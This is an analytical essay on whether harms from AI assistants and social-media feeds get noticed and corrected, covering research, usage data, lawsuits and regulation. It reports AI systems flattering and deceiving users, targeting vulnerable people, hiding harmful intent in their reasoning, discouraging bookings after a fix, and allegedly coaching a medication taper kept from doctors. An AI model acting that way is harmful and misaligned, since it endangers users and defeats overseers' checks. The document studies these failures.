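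The researchers tried two fixes, with mixed results. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell, but the benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have thought the model safer. They then had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is a small example of the failure Christiano expects, in which a fix passes the check but moves the problem somewhere harder to see.

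The model's written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. When the researchers let it reason in private before answering, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, so a developer who checked that reasoning for bad intentions would rarely have found any.

All of this happened in a simulation. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, and they concede that their set-up for advice on harmful actions was unrealistic. The models are also old and small by 2026 standards, although the problem also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had about three times as many parameters. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to single out vulnerable people, but not how often this happens in commercial assistants. OpenAI did train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in April 2025, but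 the resulting flattery was so general that ordinary users noticed it within days.

Part of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examines whether real people give feedback of this kind. The study used three large collections of people's choices between answers, and compared how agreeable the chosen and rejected answers were. In one collection, Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was more agreeable 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time, with ties in the rest. In another, Community Alignment, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

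This is milder than the experiments on flattery would suggest, and it is evidence that not all human ratings push models towards flattery. But the preference was stronger in conversations where the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the agreeable answer also led by 23 points when users made mistaken moral claims. Real ratings therefore show at least a weak counterpart to the pattern that Williams and colleagues built into their simulation, in which some users reward validation more than others. The Meta researchers did not train a model on these ratings, so they can't say whether one would learn to exploit the difference.

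### What memory does to agreement

Assistants can also treat people differently without new training, because the developer adds stored information about the user to the prompt. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an assistant, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then had a model condense each student's history into a memory profile.

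Next they gave five models ten everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. Each dilemma ended by asking whether the writer had been wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at any fault. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with only the profile.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
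|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, so the instruction may account for some of the gap. Some of the effect of conversations had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated text of the same length still raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and by 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

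Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political issues to the students. Students found that the explanations leaned further towards their views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the model had inferred those views correctly. So almost any context may make a model more agreeable, but it needs information about the user to slant an explanation towards the user's views.

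Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger but more artificial test. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to one of 953 invented people and inviting agreement with something doubtful, and sent them to 14 models. Placing that person's profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Using someone else's profile made little difference. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the rise shrank to 2.4 points.

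The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Jain and colleagues found no significant rise in GPT 5.1, the newest model they tested. Memory therefore need not cause a large rise in flattery, which is encouraging for correction. But neither result shows that a developer found this problem and fixed it. GPT 5.1 already failed to hint at any fault in 41% of its replies without context, and memory did not significantly worsen this.

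Neither study measured how often this happens in ordinary use. The student study used real histories, but covered only 38 students and ten dilemmas. The Meta study had many more cases, but used synthetic people and messages designed to provoke agreement.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

These studies measured what models wrote, not how it affected readers. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

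The first version of the study, in March 2025, reported small effects. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned to use a voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. According to Li and colleagues, the updated report found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the outcomes. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think that a voice or a personal topic makes people more or less lonely.

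People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures. The researchers allowed for how lonely each person was at the start, but they did not randomize how long people used the chatbot. A man whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and use the chatbot more without either change causing the other. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT changed anyone's loneliness overall.

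The null result covers only light use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who came to believe, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. His conversation was about 120 times as long as the average participant's total use.

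The trial also did not vary how agreeable the chatbot was or what it remembered. Its null result is therefore compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that users of a flattering assistant had lower social satisfaction, since flattery may matter more than whether people type or speak.

### Harm to a few and protection for a few

Suppose an update lowers the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation (SD) and doesn't affect anyone else. Average well-being falls by only 0.01 SD. By the rule of thumb that a test needs 16 ÷ d² people per group, where d is the effect size in SDs, a company would need about 160,000 users per group to detect the change. If it tested only the kind of user who is affected, it would need 64 per group, which it could find by screening about 3,200 people for each. If the update also raised the well-being of the other 98% by 0.02 SD, the average would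 rise by about 0.01 SD, and a large enough A/B test would support releasing it.

A large developer can easily run a test with 160,000 people per group, but its managers would dismiss a fall of 0.01 SD as negligible. Outside researchers can seldom recruit so many people. If 2% of users were affected, a trial the size of the one by Fang and colleagues would include about 20 of them, spread over nine conditions. Personalization thus makes correction depend more on the company, which has enough users to detect harm to a small group but may have a commercial reason not to look for it.

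The company also has to know which group to look for. If it checks 100 kinds of user at the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear to be harmed by chance. It can repeat the test on new users to rule these out, which takes time but is otherwise straightforward. Gullibility and loneliness are harder to check than age or country, because no company reliably knows which of its users are gullible or lonely.

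The same ability to tell users apart could help protect them. Developers can start by testing models with invented users, as the Meta researchers did. When the user in their test seemed closed to disagreement, the 14 models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average, compared with 14% when he seemed open to it. A developer that reported results separately for each type of user would see this gap before release, without reading anyone's private conversations. But such a test finds only the differences its designers think of, so it might miss a cue that a model had learned from real users.

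Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out a user's profile when a question calls for correction or disagreement. A man who asks whether his business plan will work would then get an answer that takes no account of his pride in it. This fix would be quick because it changes only the model's input. But the system would have to recognise such questions, and a good answer sometimes needs the profile, for instance if it shows that the man is already in debt.

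A developer that asks for more support for lonely or otherwise fragile users may get more flattery for them, unless it defines support carefully. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values that seemed likely to encourage flattery and had a model write marking instructions for them. They then trained a separate, small model using an AI grader that followed these instructions. The instructions for "supportiveness" were to reward answers that validated the user's views. The resulting model agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite instructions.

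Protecting users over months requires information that many of them would rather not give. To notice that someone is gradually becoming delusional, a company has to examine many of their conversations over time, and Li and colleagues warn that this must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend narrow checks, short data retention and controls that users can see. Checking users' ages, as Character.AI now has to, raises a similar but smaller problem.

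A developer could learn a good deal from the simpler experiment of withholding memory from a random share of consenting users and surveying all participants months later. The experiment on X suggests starting with new users. People who have used memory for a year may already have changed their opinions or their friends, so switching it off could show no effect even if it had done harm.

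## Records of real use: who can see a harm and trace it to the product

An experiment tests for a harm somebody already suspects. Records of ordinary use can also reveal harms nobody suspected, such as a false rumour spreading among parents or an assistant telling patients to stop taking a drug. How soon that happens depends on who holds the records and who else is allowed to look at them.

### What outsiders can see

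Researchers can study a feed without the company's help. They can collect public posts. They can record what the platform recommends to a test account or an anonymous visitor, as Faddoul and colleagues did with YouTube. They can also ask users to donate a copy of their feeds, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. A journalist who finds a dangerous video can publish the link so that anyone can check the video.

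Larger studies usually need data from the company, and companies have often withdrawn it. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In the EU, by contrast, the DSA gives researchers studying risks to society a legal route to public and private platform data.

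Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argues that assistants are harder to audit than feeds. Only the user and the company see a conversation, so an outside auditor has to persuade users to donate theirs. The main AI laws in the EU and California rely mostly on companies testing themselves by methods they choose. Belli prefers the food safety model, where the law defines what is safe and officials take samples. The comparison is good on who should set the standard but weaker on sampling, because sampling conversations, unlike sampling food, can invade people's privacy.

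Belli's contrast also leaves out that outsiders can test assistants more easily. Nobody outside Facebook can run a post through its ranking for a user of their choice, but anyone can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times. Cheng and colleagues measured flattery in 11 models this way. But such tests can't show how many real users ask the question, or how months of earlier conversation change the answer.

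Donated conversations can fill some of that gap. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A survey of about five months and a support group produced 19 usable sets of logs, with 391,562 messages. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. The chatbots were sycophantic in over 70% of their messages, and in 21% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts 69 times. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

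The logs also contained patterns that can't be seen in a single reply. For example, after either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did. This is only a correlation, and people who want a long conversation may also be more inclined to flirt. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so their figures describe such conversations but don't measure how common they are. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm.

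### Access with the company's permission

In a pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers study ordinary Claude conversations without reading them (Anthropic 2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic could check drafts for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and advice on evading its rules, but the groups were free to publish findings Anthropic disliked.

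The pilot is a limited exception to Belli's account. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and no one can read the conversations to catch the error. Anthropic's own staff reword their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because each new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised on a public collection of chats instead, but some questions that worked well on those chats gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

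The three studies are about how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. None follows users to look for lasting harm. Anthropic also provides access voluntarily, as Meta did with CrowdTangle, and has yet to decide whether it can expand the programme.

The EU may soon provide access to data that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first chatbot to receive that status. OpenAI must pay for a yearly outside audit and open data to researchers the authorities have vetted, and it has until January 2027 to comply, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

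How much this will reveal about personal conversations is uncertain. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million monthly users in the EU are only part of ChatGPT's total. Researchers who study emotional dependence need conversations in which ChatGPT may never search the web, and the Commission has not yet settled in practice whether they could get them.

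### What OpenAI counted

Companies can search all their conversations, and some have published what they found. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the estimates below. The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's total at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
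|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The first number is 0.0007 × 800 million. Adding the three numbers would count some people twice, because one person can show several signs.

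OpenAI reached its figure of 560,000 people by counting signs of illness in conversations. Some people in any large population are ill, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis or made it worse. The count would include a man who was already manic and whom ChatGPT persuaded to call his doctor. It could miss a woman whose delusion about physics grew over months of praise from ChatGPT, if she never sounded unwell. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or run a randomized trial, to establish cause. They would also have to find out what happened to people afterwards to establish harm.

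The count is also uncertain because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a search for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose, using invented error rates, that 500 users in every million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. In every million users, it would flag 400 correctly and about 300 wrongly, which gives OpenAI's 0.07%. The true number among 800 million users would be 400,000, and 43% of those flagged would be false alarms. Moore and colleagues had a similar problem. Two of them read all 133 messages that their AI model had labelled as violent thoughts, and agreed with the label in only 82 cases.

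OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. The post doesn't give the starting rate in real use. A 65% cut would leave 10.5% of replies below standard if the rate had been 30%, but about 1% if it had been 3%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the problem is shrinking.

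### What Anthropic found in Claude's conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined what the assistant did as well as how the user seemed. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or take actions they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. One Claude model set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

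| What the conversation may distort | A severe case | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 |

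Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting sending a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

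These ratings are rough. The researchers found that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass it.

The rate of severe belief distortion, 0.076%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. If each person had ten conversations a week and no one had more than one severe case, 0.76% of users would have a severe case in a given week. If a few people had most of the severe cases, the share of users would be much smaller. The study can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities because Anthropic analyzed each conversation separately.

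Sharma and colleagues also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted or made judgments against their own values, but users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. This adds real-world evidence to the experiments on flattery that ratings can reveal a harm users come to regret, but not one they still believe is an insight. However, people choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

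The researchers then checked whether a typical reward signal would discourage disempowering replies. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and used a standard model of human preferences to pick the best answer to each. Choosing the preferred answers neither reduced the rate of disempowering replies nor raised it by much. This suggests that more training on the same signal would leave the rate about the same.

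The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models. Part of it came from people discussing more personal topics, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. The kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed as well. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people send a thumbs-down about a wrong answer, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated conversations.

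Meanwhile, Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Both trends can be real, because people may bring more personal problems to an assistant as they get used to it. A company that tracked only its models' scores on a fixed test would then see improvement while the number of risky conversations grew.

### What one person's chat log can show

One person's full log can be stronger evidence than any of these percentages. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. On 27 October her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. After learning that Amazon would lay her off, Wan had worried that her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech in job interviews. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports the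 suit's central allegation, that GPT-4o gave her a day-by-day schedule for going from 400 milligrams to none in about 25 days. The suit also alleges that GPT-4o sometimes encouraged her to hide the taper from her doctors.

*The New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). As her dose fell, she described confusion and lost time. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT sometimes reassured her when it should have told her to get medical help. She took her last dose around 10 February and died about two days later. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

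OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It said that Wan had used an older model, which it has since withdrawn, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. It stressed that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

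If the newspaper and the complaint describe the log accurately, it records what the product told Wan, on which day, and what she had just written. A post-mortem test found her lamotrigine level at about a fifth of the lower end of the usual range, which is separate evidence that she had cut the dose. By contrast, if a teenager died after four years on a video app, his parents could hardly tell, even with his full viewing history, which of several hundred thousand videos contributed to his death, or whether he watched them because he was already unhappy.

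The log alone can't prove that ChatGPT caused Wan's death. She might have stopped the drug without its help, and people with epilepsy can die suddenly even when they take their medication. Companies may also dispute what a log means. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found more than 3,000 pages of his conversations with ChatGPT. Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the conversations were authentic but said they lacked the "full context" of ChatGPT's replies.

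In both cases, families and journalists read the logs only after a death, so the logs helped trace the harm to the product but came too late to help the person who died. The company could have known sooner. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the Raines' allegation that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. The rate allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If that is true, the company's systems detected the danger, but the company failed to act adequately on the warning.

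### Why slow harms escape notice

The Wan lawsuit also describes a slower change. It alleges that by 2025 she was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week and talking less to her parents. Anyone with the log can count the messages, but it is much harder to tell whether ChatGPT drew her away from her family or she turned to it for company after she had already withdrawn.

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a long history of use. They think it happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and they give three reasons why cumulative harms are easy to miss.

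One is that such harms are less visible. A user can copy a dangerous answer and send it to a journalist, but a gradual loss of confidence in her own judgement leaves no such clear evidence. A reader can find the taper in a log like Wan's by searching for the drug's name. To find a change in how a user made decisions, the reader would have to read the conversations, and 270,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 750 hours.

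Harms are also harder to trace to an assistant. People's beliefs, troubles and relationships affect both what they ask and how they take the answer, so it is hard to separate the assistant's influence from everything else in their lives.

The third reason is measurement. A test of single replies can have a clear standard and a repeatable score. To measure a change in someone's life, researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and they may disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a man who consults his assistant before every large purchase may have lost some independence, or he may have stopped wasting money.

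Li and colleagues conclude that a company can't call an assistant safe for prolonged use just because it found no unacceptable replies in a sample. This is right, but the same argument could justify suspecting an assistant forever, because a harm that leaves no trace looks the same as no harm. To prevent this, they ask researchers to specify what change would be harmful, and why. They would also require more evidence for a personal adviser than for a tool that does one limited job.

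Recent work at OpenAI and Anthropic gives some support to the idea of trajectory neglect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe replies by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. A similar method might track growing dependence, but OpenAI limits the notes to acute danger, and the extensions it mentions are to biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

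Both companies pay some attention to slow harms. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models in October 2025, and Anthropic published a study unflattering to its own product.

### What this means for acute and cumulative harm

Acute harms should be easier to attribute to assistants than to feeds. Once a company has the transcript of a harmful reply, it can try to reproduce the reply, search its records for similar ones and test a repair on the same prompts. But outsiders usually learn of a case only if the user or a relative comes forward. If the user lives alone and their family never opens the phone, the case may never become public. Companies are therefore likely to repair acute faults fairly quickly after a case becomes public, but some people will probably be harmed first.

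Outsiders can detect cumulative harm from AI assistants and trace it to the product no more easily than they could with social media feeds, and probably less easily. They would need conversation histories, which the company holds and may not keep for long. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study the trend because Anthropic deletes ordinary ones after a limited period. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized reports of harm with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Such reports would give earlier warning, though they would not establish cause. Without them, the public is most likely to learn of a slow harm when it leads to an acute one.

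## Laws and lawsuits: how long they took to reach feeds and assistants

Courts and legislators can make a company correct a fault that its users enjoy and its managers would rather keep, but they usually act years after the harm begins. Comparing those delays for feeds and assistants gives some idea of whether legal correction is getting faster. Dates alone can mislead, because a law may require a warning or an age check without changing a feed's ranking formula or an assistant's reward signal, and the company then keeps optimizing for the same thing.

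### Meta's settlement with the states

*The Wall Street Journal* began reporting in September 2021, based on Meta's internal research, that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls, and a group of American state attorneys general investigated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*. In October 2023, 29 states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed its apps to be addictive to children, hidden the risks, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

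Meta denied the allegations and tried to stop the case before trial, partly by invoking Section 230, the American law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. In August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026). The trial began on 18 August and Meta settled on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

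States sued Meta 25 months after the first news reports, and the trial began 34 months after that. The parties settled eight days later. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours of the filing. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*, the parties include 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida did not join and plans its own trial, and the settlement doesn't resolve the thousands of suits by families and school districts.

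Meta will probably pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. The total could rise to $17.1 billion, depending partly on whether rival platforms accept similar terms. The lower sum works out to $1.22 billion a year, which is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, or roughly one week of its recent profits. That is too little to make engagement ranking unprofitable, so the changes to the product matter more than the money. The main changes listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) are below.

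| Term for users under 18 | Does it change what the feed optimizes? |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift | No, but it limits how much time Meta can gain |
| No notifications at night or in school hours, by default | No |
| No display of like counts | No |
| A reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content | No |
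| A feed without personalized ranking | Yes, for teenagers who choose it |

The time limit does weaken Meta's incentive to keep the heaviest teenage users on its apps for longer. If a teenager would already spend three hours a day there, Meta no longer gains anything by tempting her to stay for a fourth. But if she spends forty minutes, Meta can still gain another eighty by making the feed more absorbing. The limit will drop to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar terms, and it would then affect many more teenagers.

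Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, objects that the agreement lets Meta define harm. The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* quotes him comparing the time limit to two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day, which would still be bad for a child. He wants Meta to address the content its recommendations deliver. He is more positive about the age checks, because the agreement sets goals for them and has outsiders test the results.

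His objection fits Christiano's argument about measurable goals. The auditor can easily check how quickly Meta answers reports, but Meta could meet that target with quick replies that help nobody. The auditor mainly evaluates whether Meta has carried out the agreed changes. Finding out whether teenagers are better off would take something like the long experiments that platforms seldom run.

Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, complains that recommendation algorithms stay on by default. This is probably the settlement's biggest weakness in correcting how feeds rank content, since few users change such settings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also complains, in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), that more is needed to address the data practices behind the harm.

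The terms that depend on rivals are sensible because if only one platform limits teenagers' use, they may move to a competitor. A company that expects this will resist any correction that reduces usage. Developers of assistants face the same problem if users prefer flattery, so a settlement with one developer might need similar terms to remain effective.

Two juries had found against Meta earlier in 2026. New Mexico, which sued separately, won a $375 million verdict and later $567 million for abatement, or work to reduce the harm. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood.

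Some changes came before any verdict. In September 2024, eleven months after the states sued, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which limit content and messages by default. But a lawsuit can also prompt changes that achieve little. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that, according to an internal document at the trial, only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a reminder that Instagram had promoted as a safety feature. The settlement now bars Meta from making misleading claims about such features, and the states can enforce that ban directly.

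### The EU's findings on TikTok and Meta

American law has mostly restricted access to the feed. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, has begun to ask for changes to how the feed is ranked. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, within a year of the law taking effect for them.

The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok took much longer, coming in February 2026, two years after the case opened (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that it wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

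Meta received similar findings in July, 26 months after its case opened. Duffy (2026) reports in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* that Meta pointed to Teen Accounts in its defence. The Commission replied in effect that users can easily dismiss time reminders, and that parental controls demand time and technical skill from parents. Independent evidence supports some of this criticism. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find.

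The most far-reaching finding followed on 6 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows more and more videos about sadness or body image to a user who shows interest in them. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission thinks TikTok's ranking puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something. The suggested remedies include giving those requests more weight and no longer using viewing time to choose videos.

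Removing viewing time from a feed's ranking formula could reverse the order of its videos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TikTok gives a video one point for each second the user will probably watch, adds 20 times the probability of a like, and subtracts 50 times the probability that she will press "not interested".

| Video | Expected seconds | P(like) | P("not interested") | Score | Score without viewing time |
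|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme diet | 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 31 | −9 |
| Cooking | 20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 21 | 1 |

The girl in this example watches diet videos but would rather see fewer. Her objections barely affect the ranking when the formula includes viewing time. Removing viewing time puts the cooking video first.

This remedy works less well for a girl who wants the diet videos and likes every one. Her stated preferences match her viewing time, as they did for fans of extremist channels on YouTube. TikTok would need some other measure of harm to protect her. The Commission's suggestion that TikTok regularly test its algorithm could help, but only if the tests measure more than satisfaction.

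TikTok called the February findings "entirely meritless". Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes the company as calling the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". All these findings are still preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission's final decision. So no EU decision has yet forced either company to change its ranking.

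The DSA allows fines of 6% of global turnover, which would cost Meta over $12 billion at once, about as much as the American settlement probably will over ten years. But the first fine under the DSA, against X in December 2025, was £104 million. It concerned the blue check marks on accounts, the transparency of advertising and researchers' access to data, not what X's ranking rewards.

The Commission can act quickly when the feature is new. In April 2024 it opened a case on TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users in France and Spain rewards for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw them from the EU legally binding. As Collingridge's dilemma largely predicts, it was easier for TikTok to give up a feature that was only weeks old in those countries than it would be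 to disable viewing time, which would change the product everywhere in the EU.

### Whether an assistant's answer is a product or speech

Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against Character.AI in Florida in October 2024, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of the app's characters. She argued that the app was a defective product. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote.

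In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed claims that treated the app as a product, as long as they concerned flaws in its design and not the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by a trial judge, so other courts need not follow it. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case never produced a verdict or a ruling on appeal.

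The distinction between design and ideas could matter a great deal for lawsuits over sycophancy. Courts are reluctant to punish opinions, and an assistant's praise for a foolish plan looks like one, but a developer's decision to reward a model for user approval looks more like a design choice. A plaintiff would therefore do better to challenge that decision than any particular answer. To do so she would need the company's training records, which she could usually get only after a court had let her case proceed.

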